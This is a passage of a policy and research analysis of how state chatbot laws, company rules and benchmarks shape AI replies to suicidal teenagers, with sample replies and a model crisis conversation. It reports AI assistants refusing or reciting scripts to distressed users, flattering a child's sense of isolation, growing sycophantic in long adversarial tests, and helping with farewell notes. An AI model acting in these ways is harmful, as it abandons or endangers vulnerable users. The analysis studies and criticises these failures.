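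That is a reasonable worry, and the setting also shows that OpenAI has not tried to remove warmth from the product. But a settings menu is an odd place to put it. A lonely teenager can choose an enthusiastic companion for everyday chat, while one who opens the app in a crisis is unlikely to change the settings first. The evidence on dependence instead suggests a moderate tone from day to day and plain concern for anyone in distress, whatever their settings.

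### How other companies treat minors

Other companies have mostly restricted who can use a product or which subjects it discusses, a blunter approach than regulating how it words its replies. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors. Google lets teenagers use Gemini, and lets children under 13 use it through parent-managed accounts with extra content filters.

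Meta came closest to requiring cold replies. In August 2025, after Reuters reported that the company's internal guidelines had allowed romantic conversations with children, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources instead. Applied literally, that rule produces reply B, the hotline script. The scandal was about romance, so Meta could have fixed it without changing how its chatbots discussed suicide. This is the best example of a company responding to a problem with chatbot relationships by also restricting conversations about distress. However, Meta presented the change as an extra precaution and may have refined it since.

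Anthropic's constitution for Claude offers a better model for a rule on dependence. It allows Claude to support a person who relies on it emotionally while showing that it cares about the person having other support. A rule like this addresses dependence by encouraging users to turn to other people as well, and the assistant can still express concern. Unfortunately, Anthropic wrote the constitution for a product that excludes minors.

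### What the state laws forbid

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve state laws on companion chatbots, a narrower category than the chatbot laws JCOTS counted. Ten of the twelve place extra duties on companies when the user is a minor. The label "companion" is misleading because several of the laws, including Colorado's and Connecticut's, apply to almost any chatbot that simulates human conversation. ChatGPT may therefore legally count as a companion chatbot even when it isn't used as one.

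Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a company that has reason to believe a user is a minor to take reasonable measures to prevent statements that would lead a reasonable person to think they were talking to a human. Examples include claims to be sentient, expressions of romantic interest, and statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user".

That phrase describes a chatbot that pretends to depend on a child, not a child who depends on a chatbot. "I'd miss you terribly", from reply D, is an example. "It sounds as if you're in a lot of pain" is not, because it acknowledges the child's distress without claiming to need the child. A company might argue that reply D is legal if the screen makes it obvious that the user is talking to a machine, since the clause is about being mistaken for a human. That argument is weak because the clause explicitly mentions dependence.

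Oregon also bars a "system of rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behaviour or keep a minor chatting. Telling someone that their loneliness makes sense is not a system, even if a lawyer might worry that it is an affirmation, and its purpose in a crisis is not to extend the session.

The rules are harder to apply when a minor wants to end a conversation. The chatbot must not send unsolicited messages of simulated distress or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy. If the 15-year-old types "I'm going now" after talking about suicide, replying "Please don't go, I'm so worried about you" could break the rule. Asking "Before you go, are you safe right now?" almost certainly would not, and is more useful.

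Colorado's law is more ambiguous. Governor Jared Polis signed House Bill 26-1263 in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires reasonable measures against any response that "simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports", but does not specify whose dependence it means. Colorado House Democrats take it to mean the child's. They describe the clause as preventing chatbots from creating dependence through role-play, romantic or sexual conversation, or false claims to be human, and do not list expressions of concern among the causes.

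The state's attorney general has drafted rules that settle most of the doubt. Rule 11.4 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* lists what companies should test their safeguards against:

- suggesting that the user is talking to a human
- claiming to be in a romantic relationship between an adult and a minor
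- encouraging a minor to withdraw from trusted adults or to put the chatbot ahead of them
- encouraging secrecy about the conversations
- presenting the chatbot as the child's main or preferred relationship, or as uniquely able to understand or care for them
- using loneliness, guilt or distress to keep the child talking

Nothing on this list describes reply C. Several items would have addressed the worst allegations in the lawsuits over Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer. The list rules out "You'll always have me" in reply D, and probably "I'd notice" too, because that line offers the chatbot as the exception to a child who thinks nobody cares.

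The list may not become law in this form. Tobey and colleagues report that the attorney general released the draft on 11 August and accepted comments until 26 October. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, which explains the draft, warns that the adopted version may include significant changes.

Washington's law targets "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The engrossed version, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), gives eight examples, including excessive praise meant to foster attachment, romantic bonds, simulated distress when a user wants to leave, promoting isolation from family or friends, and encouraging a minor to withhold information from parents. Telling a minor "I'm glad you told me"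 would be safe, since it is neither excessive nor meant to foster attachment. The legislature also recognised in its findings that these chatbots can offer accessible emotional support, so it would be odd to read the law as a ban on support.

### The five replies under these rules

The table shows how each set of relational rules applies to the five replies to "I don't want to be here any more. Nobody would even notice." The last column covers a separate duty, found in all of the laws, to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis help.

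| Reply | OpenAI's rules for teens | Oregon | Washington | Colorado, with draft rules | Connecticut's mental health clause | Gives a crisis referral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (refusal) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No |
| B (hotline script) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |
| C (concerned) | Allowed, though "I'm really sorry" is unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Yes |
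| D (companion-like) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | No |
| E (sycophantic) | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | No |

These are readings of the text. No court has interpreted the clauses, because all four laws take effect in 2027.

The relational rules work as their supporters intended against reply D, but they are much less effective against reply E. Telling a child that most people are too self-absorbed to notice them might count as promoting isolation, but Washington's clause applies only to outputs "designed" to do that, and Oregon's dependence clause doesn't cover agreement. Oregon's separate requirement that companies prevent content that encourages suicidal thoughts might cover reply E. These clauses do surprisingly little about sycophancy, given that it is central to many of the lawsuits.

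The relational rules also allow the refusal in reply A. Only the duty to refer rules it out, so a company subject to these laws can't leave the 15-year-old with nothing, and the legal minimum for a first reply is B. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a similar commitment, that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. The laws also allow a company to write C but do little to encourage it.

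On-screen notices may make reply C easier to write. Colorado's draft requires a disclaimer that stays visible to minors throughout the conversation, in type at least as large as any other text on the screen. If a teenager can always see that they are talking to an AI, the assistant can mention it briefly and focus the rest of the reply on the teenager.

### Where the laws do favour a colder reply

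The exemptions in these rules support the fifth premise better. Oregon exempts a chatbot inside a video game only if the chatbot does not respond to input on topics such as mental health and self-harm. Washington exempts one only if it cannot discuss those topics. Colorado's draft rules exempt simple rule-based chatbots, provided they can't hold a conversation about suicidal thoughts.

A company that wants to stay outside these laws therefore has a reason to build reply A. The exemptions are understandable, since legislators did not want to regulate every talking character in a game, and a character that can't discuss suicide can't encourage it. But a 13-year-old may well type something desperate to whichever chatbot is open. Under a literal reading of Oregon's wording, even showing a crisis line's number would be a response, and the game could lose its exemption. A legislature could fix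 this by adding a sentence that allows exempt products to show a fixed referral.

Colorado created a similar incentive for chat features inside other software. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* added an exemption for features that are not designed to "simulate emotional companionship". Under draft Rule 8.2, signs that a feature is designed to do this include the company promoting or failing to address outputs that "simulate empathy" and offer nonjudgmental responses and continual validation. Other signs are a name or avatar for the chatbot and a memory of past conversations.

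Regulators would weigh these signs together, so a homework app should not lose its exemption over one kind sentence. But this is still the clearest case of an official text treating empathy as evidence against a product. It also groups empathy, which people in a crisis usually want, with constant validation, which is a fair warning sign. The effect will probably be weakest on ChatGPT, which the law covers anyway, and strongest on small products whose makers would rather not be covered.

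Connecticut's law could have a bigger effect. Most states require reasonable measures to prevent certain outputs, but Connecticut forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors at all if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" any of a list of harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues describe one item on that list, "offering mental health services" outside narrow exceptions, as unique among the twelve laws.

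Expressing concern and asking about suicide are probably not mental health services, since teachers and sports coaches do both without a licence. But it is hard to tell whether suggesting a breathing exercise or helping a teenager plan how to get through the night would count. And because the test is what the chatbot is capable of, a careful reply to the 15-year-old would not protect a company whose model could give another child a course of therapy if asked, as almost any general-purpose model could. A company that follows the clause literally has to either remove that ability for minors, probably by making the assistant avoid mental health entirely, or exclude minors from the product. Either would do more harm to a teenager in distress than any of the clauses on dependence.

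### Whether an assistant may write first

Washington's first example of a manipulative technique, "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship", is the hardest to reconcile with the research on caring contacts. Reply D breaks this rule when it asks the teenager to promise to come back tomorrow, and few people would want to keep that sentence. But caring contacts depend on unsolicited messages. It is unclear whether the assistant could legally send this one a week after the crisis: "Last week you were thinking about talking to your mum. I hope it went well. There's no need to reply."

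On a broad reading, the rule forbids the message, which arrives as an app notification on an emotional subject and reopens the conversation when tapped. The legislature limited several of the other examples to statements "designed" to have a bad effect but put no such limit on this one, which suggests that good intentions are no defence. On a narrow reading, all eight examples illustrate manipulation that starts or prolongs an emotional relationship, and a single message that asks for nothing and points to a parent does neither. The narrow reading seems better, because the general phrase comes first and the examples explain it, but a company's lawyers would have little reason to rely on it.

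Other laws discourage the same message without banning it. Oregon's definition of an AI companion has three parts, one of which is asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. "How did it go with your mum?", sent a week later, counts as unprompted, but "Are you thinking about suicide?" in reply C doesn't, because it responds directly to what the user wrote. A company can keep its assistant outside the definition by making sure it never writes first.

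Colorado's draft rules would set minors' accounts by default not to retain information from earlier conversations, so the assistant might have no record of the crisis. The rules would let companies keep data for the minimum period necessary to safeguard a minor, and a company might be able to use that provision to send a follow-up message.

Nobody has shown that automated caring messages protect anyone, so the loss is smaller than it appears. Washington's rule also makes sense, because a company that profits from use could describe almost any nagging notification as concern. Caring contacts from a crisis line or hospital remain legal, and an assistant could offer to put a teenager in touch with a service that sends them. When the teenager returns on their own, the assistant can also ask how things went, if it has a record of the earlier conversation.

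The rule may prevent the three-armed trial that could show whether a program's messages help, because the trial would need a program to send messages to young people unprompted. Washington could allow this with a narrow exception for follow-up after a crisis, limited to a few messages that name a human source of help and give the recipient a way to stop them.

### Whether liability makes companies too cautious

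Companies often do more than a law requires when its wording is vague and mistakes are expensive. Oregon lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Healthier Colorado (2026), a health advocacy group that welcomed Colorado's law, says the penalty there is $1,000 per violation, with no cap on the total.

Suppose an assistant has written a sentence like "I'm worried about you" to 100,000 minors, and the company's lawyers think there is a 1% chance that a court will treat such sentences as violations. At $1,000 per violation, the company risks a $100 million penalty, which is an expected cost of $1 million. Deleting the sentence costs it almost nothing. An overly affectionate chatbot leaves hundreds of pages for a lawyer to read, while a teenager who gets a flat reply and closes the app leaves only a short, harmless-looking transcript. The teenager's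 family is unlikely ever to learn of the conversation.

This probably exaggerates the danger. Oregon and Colorado require only reasonable measures against simulated dependence, so one stray phrase is not automatically a violation. Colorado's draft also gives companies credit for testing their safeguards in realistic scenarios, monitoring the results and fixing problems. A company with records of testing replies like C against the list in Rule 11.4 would be in a fairly strong position. A death after a badly handled conversation could also cost a company far more than a fine over a kind sentence would.

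Child-safety groups are more concerned that companies do too little. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, Torney and Radesky called several of its commitments the right ones but asked for evidence that they worked. In *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, Bonifacic (2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested the product extensively, found that it failed in five key areas and rated it an unacceptable risk. The group published its findings on 8 October 2026. It is hard to argue that the rules have made the industry too careful if a leading company's product for teenagers still fails such tests.

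Murray, a reporter at *The Denver Post*, writes that Colorado's bill was controversial partly because supporters of tight regulation thought the final version too weak. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), which EPIC submitted with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay, similarly urges Colorado to read its law on automated decisions broadly, so that companies cannot exploit loopholes, and gives little weight to complaints about the burden. The three groups also helped to write a model chatbot bill that seven states considered in 2026. Their reasoning suits disclosure rules, where an overcautious company only tells people more than it has to, but it applies less well to chatbots, because an overcautious chatbot may turn away a child in distress.

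Both sides could be right about the same product, since an assistant can flatter a teenager for weeks and then recite a script on the night they mention suicide. A rule aimed only at the flattery could make the scripted response worse. An instruction to avoid emotional dependence could plausibly make a model colder by accident, as the accuracy instruction did in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. It would probably do so more easily, because emotional dependence is more closely related to warmth than accuracy is.

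Clearer rules would help more than weaker ones. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, asked Colorado to clarify the law's exemptions and specify what a crisis protocol must contain (FPF, 2026). The draft that followed gives examples of how landlords and banks can comply with the rules on automated decisions, but none of an acceptable reply to a distressed child. It would also require companies to report how many of their crisis referrals went to users who were really at risk. Those figures would show needless referrals, but not whether replies had become colder. An example like reply C, with a statement that concern for a user's safety does not simulate dependence, would give cautious developers something to rely on.

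No published study seems to have measured whether the rules have made assistants colder. Such a study would be easy to run without involving any children. Researchers could send the same messages of distress from teenage and adult test accounts, before and after the laws take effect in January 2027, and have raters judge the replies without knowing which account received them. Researchers should collect the first set of replies before the end of December. If 80% of replies to adults and 70% of replies to teenagers acknowledged the user's feelings, about 300 replies to each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing states instead would reveal little, because companies tend to run one version of an assistant nationwide.

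## What a reply to a young person in crisis should contain

The rules let developers write a concerned reply like C, but give little guidance on what else it should contain or what should follow. Crisis line workers and clinicians who treat suicidal adolescents have worked this out in some detail. They ask directly about suicide, find out how much danger the person is in, and stay with them until someone else can help. Current AI models recognise distress and sound kind fairly reliably, but they are worse at these steps.

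### What crisis counsellors and clinicians do

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 American crisis centres. Its risk assessment standards, which Thomas Joiner helped write in 2007, require counsellors to ask callers about suicide instead of waiting for them to bring it up. Counsellors then assess how much the person wants to die, whether they could act on it, whether they intend to, and what might hold them back, such as family or plans for the future.

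Under the Lifeline's guidelines, counsellors should work with a caller in immediate danger and choose the least invasive option that will keep the caller safe, sending emergency services without the caller's agreement only as a last resort. Madelyn Gould and colleagues studied 491 such calls in 2016. Counsellors got callers to collaborate on staying safe in 76% of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration in 25%. An assistant usually can't send anyone, so it depends on the user's cooperation even more than a counsellor does.

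The 2022 *Blueprint for Youth Suicide Prevention*, from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, recommends that doctors screen every patient aged 12 or over for suicide risk, and children aged 8 to 11 when there is a clinical reason. A patient who screens positive gets a short safety assessment, which determines whether they need an emergency evaluation, a referral or only follow-up. The Blueprint also advises doctors to talk to the patient alone for part of the visit, then involve the parents in keeping the patient safe.

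One short screening tool that the blueprint recommends has four yes-or-no questions, plus a fifth about current suicidal thoughts for anyone who answers yes to any of them. In the study that developed it, with 524 emergency patients aged 10 to 21, the four questions identified 97% of those whom a longer questionnaire found to be at risk. They also flagged about 12% of the others. An assistant could easily ask similar questions, but they may not work as well when a chatbot asks them.

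For patients who can go home, clinicians often write a safety plan with them. The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the usual version, which has six steps:

1. Recognise the warning signs that a crisis is starting.
2. Try things that help without anyone else, such as music or a walk.
3. Go to people and places that provide distraction.
4. Contact family or friends who can help with the crisis itself.
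5. Contact professionals or a crisis line.
6. Make the surroundings safer by putting anything dangerous out of reach.

A patient with a safety plan works down its list of steps until the crisis eases, but goes straight to emergency help if the danger is immediate. In a 2018 study of 1,640 patients at American veterans' hospitals, 3.0% of those who received a safety plan and follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour within six months, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. The study did not assign hospitals at random, and the calls may explain part of the difference. Adolescents also depend on adults for several of the steps, especially the last.

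Assistants are not clinicians, so advice for ordinary people may be a better model. The *#chatsafe* guidelines, which Jo Robinson's team in Melbourne developed with young people, explain how to talk safely about suicide online. They advise someone who is worried about a friend to say so, ask directly about suicide, encourage the friend to get help and avoid promising secrecy. A 16-year-old can follow this advice by text message, so an assistant should be able to follow most of it.

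### Whether asking about suicide does harm

Developers may worry that asking a 15-year-old about suicide could put the idea into their head. Gould and colleagues tested this in a trial of 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State, published in 2005. They randomly assigned classes to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, every class completed a second survey that included those questions.

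The students in the first group were no more distressed than the others, either straight after the first survey or two days later. They were also about equally likely to report having had suicidal thoughts since that survey (4.7% compared with 3.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Among students who were depressed or had attempted suicide before, there were signs that the questions had helped slightly.

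Later research supports this. A 2014 review by Tommy Dazzi and colleagues covered 13 studies of adults and adolescents, and none found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people answered questions about suicide. Christopher DeCou and Matthew Schumann reached a similar conclusion in a 2018 meta-analysis.

This result probably transfers to chatbots better than the results on caring contacts, because the students answered a questionnaire and the question was safe without a human relationship. But the researchers had clinicians ready to follow up with students at risk. None of these studies tested what would happen if an assistant asked the question, received a yes and then changed the subject.

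### The legal minimum

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026, according to *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Both require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve state laws on companion chatbots require companies to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Several also cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence to others.

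Oregon's law goes furthest on what should happen next. It requires a referral with contact details and a link for 988. For users under 25, a company can instead offer an accredited youth line, where other young people provide support. If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, the company must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practices and expertise. A company that only repeated the number would struggle to show it had met this requirement, since crisis counsellors and clinicians ask more questions at that point. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to escalate their response to repeated or severe signs of crisis, but they don't set a clinical standard.

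Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. This requirement could rule out a simple list of alarming words, which would miss a message like "Nobody would even notice" and flag a student writing an essay about *Romeo and Juliet*. But a company could measure ideation accurately and still give a poor reply.

Oregon will also require companies to publish their protocols and report each year how many referrals they made. Publishing the protocols should be quite useful, because clinicians could then criticise them. The count is less useful, because a company could double it by making its detector more sensitive, and it doesn't show how many teenagers contacted anyone.

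### How well current models reply

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, *TIME*, October 2026) reported that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. The article appears to describe the same research as *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and, for each conversation, a list of things a good reply should do. Three AI judges then checked each model's final reply against the list.

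The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. The scores varied widely between types of criteria:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best score by any model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion without flattery or seeming too human | 85.2% | 96.9% |
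| Recognise the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give the right crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Suggest steps that reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Explain that it is not a clinician or a replacement for one | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Most models gave kind replies, and coldness was not their main fault. Several scored above 85% on compassion but below 50% on reducing distress, so a frightened teenager may feel understood and still not know what to do next.

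The result on referrals is less alarming than the *TIME* headline. When models had fully recognised a crisis, they left out at least one recommended resource or safety step 35.3% of the time. But when Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations, they found that 94.5% included some route to human help, though the advice was often generic or incomplete. In 21% of the longer conversations they examined, the model had mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of the final reply. A user can scroll up to find it, but someone in a crisis may not think to.

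The benchmark also rewards long replies. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. Few teenagers in crisis would read a reply that long, so training a model to satisfy every criterion at once could easily make it worse at talking to them.

AI models are also weak at asking questions. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, most of them in several configurations, on 200 simulated patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. Some patients were suicidal or harming themselves, while others faced domestic violence or misused drugs or alcohol. Nearly every configuration did well on clinical judgement, with an average of 99.8 out of 100. The average for exploring the risk was 79.9, and individual scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. The weaker models offered support without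 finding out how much danger the patient was in.

Telling models to act like therapists mainly helped the weaker ones, and giving models more time to reason made no difference on average. The best models scored above 90 on exploring risk, so this weakness is not a limit of the technology. However, the simulated patients may have been easier to talk to than real ones. Vowels and colleagues checked the simulations against conversations with real users, none of whom were at risk.

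### Tests of minors and long conversations

Both benchmarks provide little evidence about teenagers. In the tests by Rein and colleagues, models scored almost the same with users under 18 (70.7%) as with adults (71.0%). But the criteria did not require different resources for minors, so a model could score well without mentioning a parent, teacher or school counsellor.

OpenAI began publishing separate results for users under 18 in August 2026. Its safety report *GPT-5.6* (2026) found that 98.7% of the updated GPT-5.6 Sol's replies to difficult test messages about self-harm complied with the company's policy for teenagers. The figure was 92.1% for emotional reliance and 80.8% for eating disorders. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for minors, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders.

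These are good results, but the tests measure only whether a reply breaks the rules. A refusal like A or a hotline script like B could probably pass, so the tests can't show whether OpenAI's limits on emotional reliance have made its models colder towards teenagers.

Long conversations are harder. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated users who adapted to its replies and tried to draw it into breaking policy. In conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its replies followed policy, down from 96.7% for the previous model. OpenAI designed the test to be difficult and did not see a similar decline when it tried the model with real users. But a company's newest model can get worse at handling these conversations while improving at other things.

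Rein and colleagues collected 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make a small Google model misbehave. The model misbehaved in 18 of them, most often by agreeing too readily with the user. Twenty hostile conversations with one small model can't show how often this happens to ordinary users, but they do show that a good first reply doesn't guarantee good replies later in a long conversation.

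The largest independent test had more encouraging results. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated over 50,000 conversations of about 20 messages each, using 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they were much better than older ones at connecting users to human support. However, they still helped with tasks that should have raised concern, such as writing a farewell note. Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the findings, notes that a model may recommend support and provide worrying material in the same reply. Such a reply is inadequate even if it includes a kind sentence and a phone number.

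Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. The finding comes from 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, which 50 clinicians designed for the company Mpathic.

Earlier tests found more basic failures. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes October 2025 research in which Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers in 75 conversations with 25 chatbots. General-purpose assistants failed to suggest suitable help in about a quarter of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse, including on empathy. One told a supposedly suicidal user that it had no interest in their life. That reply came from a chatbot designed to play a character, not from a developer's rule on dependence.

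Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports tests that the group ran with psychiatrists at Stanford, using teen accounts where they existed. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI usually gave suitable replies to a single clear message about suicide, but missed warning signs that emerged gradually over a long conversation. The group recommended that teenagers not use chatbots for emotional support at all. Companies have since replaced all the models it tested, so the findings are mostly of historical interest.

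Common Sense Media also criticised chatbots for ending replies with questions that kept teenagers talking, and called for a rapid handoff to a person instead. The criticism is fair for questions like "Do you want to talk more about this?", but an assistant needs to ask "Are you thinking about suicide?" before it can judge how urgent the handoff is.

Four of the five tests below score tone at least partly, but none measures what tone does to the user:

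| Test | Length of conversation | Is tone part of the score? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rein and colleagues, October 2026 | One message or, usually, three | Yes, as compassion |
| Vowels and colleagues, September 2026 | Up to 20 turns | Yes, as supportive conversation |
| OpenAI, simulated users, August 2026 | Extended | No, only compliance with policy |
| Common Sense Media, November 2025 | Single messages and long conversations | Partly, as empathetic validation |
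| Brewster and colleagues, October 2025 | One conversation per scenario | Yes, as empathy |

Even experts often disagree about tone. When three clinicians judged the same replies for Rein and colleagues, a typical pair agreed 80% of the time on whether a reply met a criterion for compassion, compared with 90% for crisis resources. This gives a company that wants consistent scores a reason to measure whether replies include crisis resources and leave out compassion.

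### The parts of a good reply

Seven elements recur in the human standards or have support from research on chatbots. They don't all belong in the first message.

| Element | Main reason to include it | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledge the feeling | People tend to say more to someone who sounds concerned | Moderate, mostly from observation |
| Ask directly about suicide | The assistant can't judge the danger otherwise | Strong that asking is safe, weaker that it helps when an AI asks |
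| Be plain about being an AI | The user needs to know that nobody is on their way | Moderate, since adult users rated honesty about limits highly |
| Refuse harmful information without ending the conversation | The information could kill, and an abrupt exit can feel like rejection | Strong reasons to refuse, but only small studies on how to do it |
| Name a person the user can reach | A relative or teacher can come in person | Weak, from one survey of adults |
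| Offer a crisis line | A trained human can answer at any hour | Moderate, though many users ignore a bare number |
| Stay until a person takes over | The user may lose their nerve on the way | Weak, mainly an extension of crisis-line practice |

The fourth element is to keep the conversation going while refusing a dangerous request, and it is the one developers are most likely to get only half right. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) also warns against withdrawing when a user mentions suicide. If a teenager asks for something dangerous, the assistant can write: "I won't help with anything that could hurt you. But I don't want to leave it there. What's happened tonight?" This reply is as firm a refusal as reply A, but it also gives the teenager a question to answer.

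A bad safety filter can cause the same problem without a refusal. Rein and colleagues found that one model returned a blank reply in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that checks only for harmful words would pass every blank reply.

Stock phrases can also spoil a reply that has all the right parts. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of three older models on over 2,000 messages, found that they often gave formulaic replies that sounded inauthentic. Mentioning one detail from the user's message would help. For example, "Feeling that nobody would notice sounds incredibly lonely" is barely longer than "I'm sorry you're going through this", but it responds to something the user said.

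The best handoff would be to a human in the same conversation, so that the user doesn't have to start again with a stranger. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) describes a service in which AI looks for signs of suicidal thoughts while human moderators are present live. The company that runs the service also ran the study, so its results should be treated with some caution. This arrangement would be expensive for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. A cheaper version would open a chat with a crisis line inside the app and, with the user's permission, pass on a short summary.

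### A conversation with a teenager who won't tell a parent

If the 15-year-old writes, "I don't want to be here any more. Nobody would even notice," a good first reply could be shorter than reply C: "Feeling that nobody would notice sounds really lonely. I'm an AI, so I can't be there with you, but we can keep talking. Are you thinking about suicide? You can also call or text 988 any time tonight."

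This reply leaves out C's question about an adult nearby. In the Dutch text chats, adding a closed question to an empathetic message seemed to cancel the benefit of the empathy, so it makes sense to ask only the question that can't wait. The reply includes the number in case the teenager never writes again.

The teenager answers, "Yeah. I think about it a lot. I'm not going to do anything tonight. But I'm NOT telling my mum so don't even say it." It is better to find out why the teenager refuses than to recommend telling a parent anyway or give up on the idea, as many assistants would. The assistant could reply, "Thank you for being so straight about it. That's a lot to carry alone. I won't argue with you about your mum. What do you think would happen if she knew? And if tonight starts to feel different, call or text 988 straight away, or 911 if you might be about to hurt yourself."

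The question about the mother is open-ended, and the answer affects what help the teenager needs. A teenager who fears she would be upset needs help telling her, but one who fears she would hit them needs a different adult to turn to. The assistant should also not rely too heavily on "I'm not going to do anything tonight", because suicidal feelings can change within hours.

The third message is "She'd cry and blame herself. She's got enough going on. Are you going to tell her?" The young person is worried about being a burden and is asking about privacy, and the assistant should answer both honestly: "It makes sense that you want to protect her. But most parents would far rather have a horrible evening than not know. I can't promise this will stay private. If your account is linked to hers, she could get an alert if you seem to be in serious danger. She doesn't have to be the first person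 you tell, though. Who else could you talk to tonight? It could be an aunt, a friend's parent or someone at school."

"It makes sense that you want to protect her" validates the feeling without accepting that the teenager is a burden. The sentence about alerts may reduce the teenager's trust in the assistant, but a false promise of privacy would reduce it more once someone at home was alerted, and might teach the teenager never to tell anyone again. The developer has to give the assistant accurate information about the account, because an assistant that guesses could promise privacy that doesn't exist or warn of alerts that would never be sent.

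The teenager replies, "My aunt maybe. But I wouldn't know what to say." A postcard or a list of phone numbers can't help with that, but the assistant can suggest the words: "You could send her this: 'I'm having a really bad night and I've been thinking about suicide. Can you call me?' You can change the words if they don't sound like you, and you can keep writing to me while you wait. If she hasn't answered in ten minutes, I'd like you to text 988, and I'll help you with the first line. For now, could you sit somewhere that isn't your room, and keep away from anything you might use to hurt yourself?"

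This reply covers the last three steps of a safety plan without calling it one. It names a person, sets a time limit and provides a fallback. The message to the aunt uses the word "suicide" because "a really bad night" could get only a sympathetic emoji. Once the aunt calls, the assistant should stop competing for the teenager's attention and encourage them to stay on the phone with her.

If the teenager says they might act tonight, the assistant should ask them, before anything else, to call 988 or 911 or wake the nearest safe adult, and it should keep its messages very short. If they refuse to contact anyone, the assistant could bring up the crisis line again, mention that they can text it without giving a name, and help them find ways to make the next few hours safer. It should not threaten to end the conversation to force them to agree.

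None of the four replies requires the assistant to claim feelings or friendship, and all of them would fit the rules on relational language. But they apply the human standards without having been tested, and real teenagers are less cooperative. Many would stop replying after the second message. The exchange also assumes the teenager has an aunt to turn to, but some of the loneliest users would have nobody to name when asked "Who else could you talk to?" For them, a youth line or a school counsellor the next morning may be the best available option.

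### Parental alerts and confidentiality

Parents whose ChatGPT accounts are linked to their teenager's can receive an alert in what OpenAI calls limited high-risk situations, even if the teenager refuses to contact them. In August 2026, the company added alerts about eating disorders. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), an automated system flags a conversation, trained staff review it, and the company shares only the minimum a parent needs to help. Parents learn that their child may be in danger but don't receive the conversation.

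Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how accurate its alerts are. Torney and Radesky point out that it is also unclear how well the company identifies teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. A teenager without a linked account will never trigger an alert, however good the detection is.

Flagging teenagers accurately is difficult because acute danger is rare. Suppose 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 500 of them show signs of acute danger in a given month. If the automated system catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 400 teenagers correctly and 995 by mistake, so fewer than a third of its flags will be right. If the reviewers then dismiss 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real cases, parents will receive 360 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. The parents of the other 140 teenagers in danger will receive no alert.

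These numbers are invented, but they show why human review matters so much. They also suggest that parents should not take silence as reassurance.

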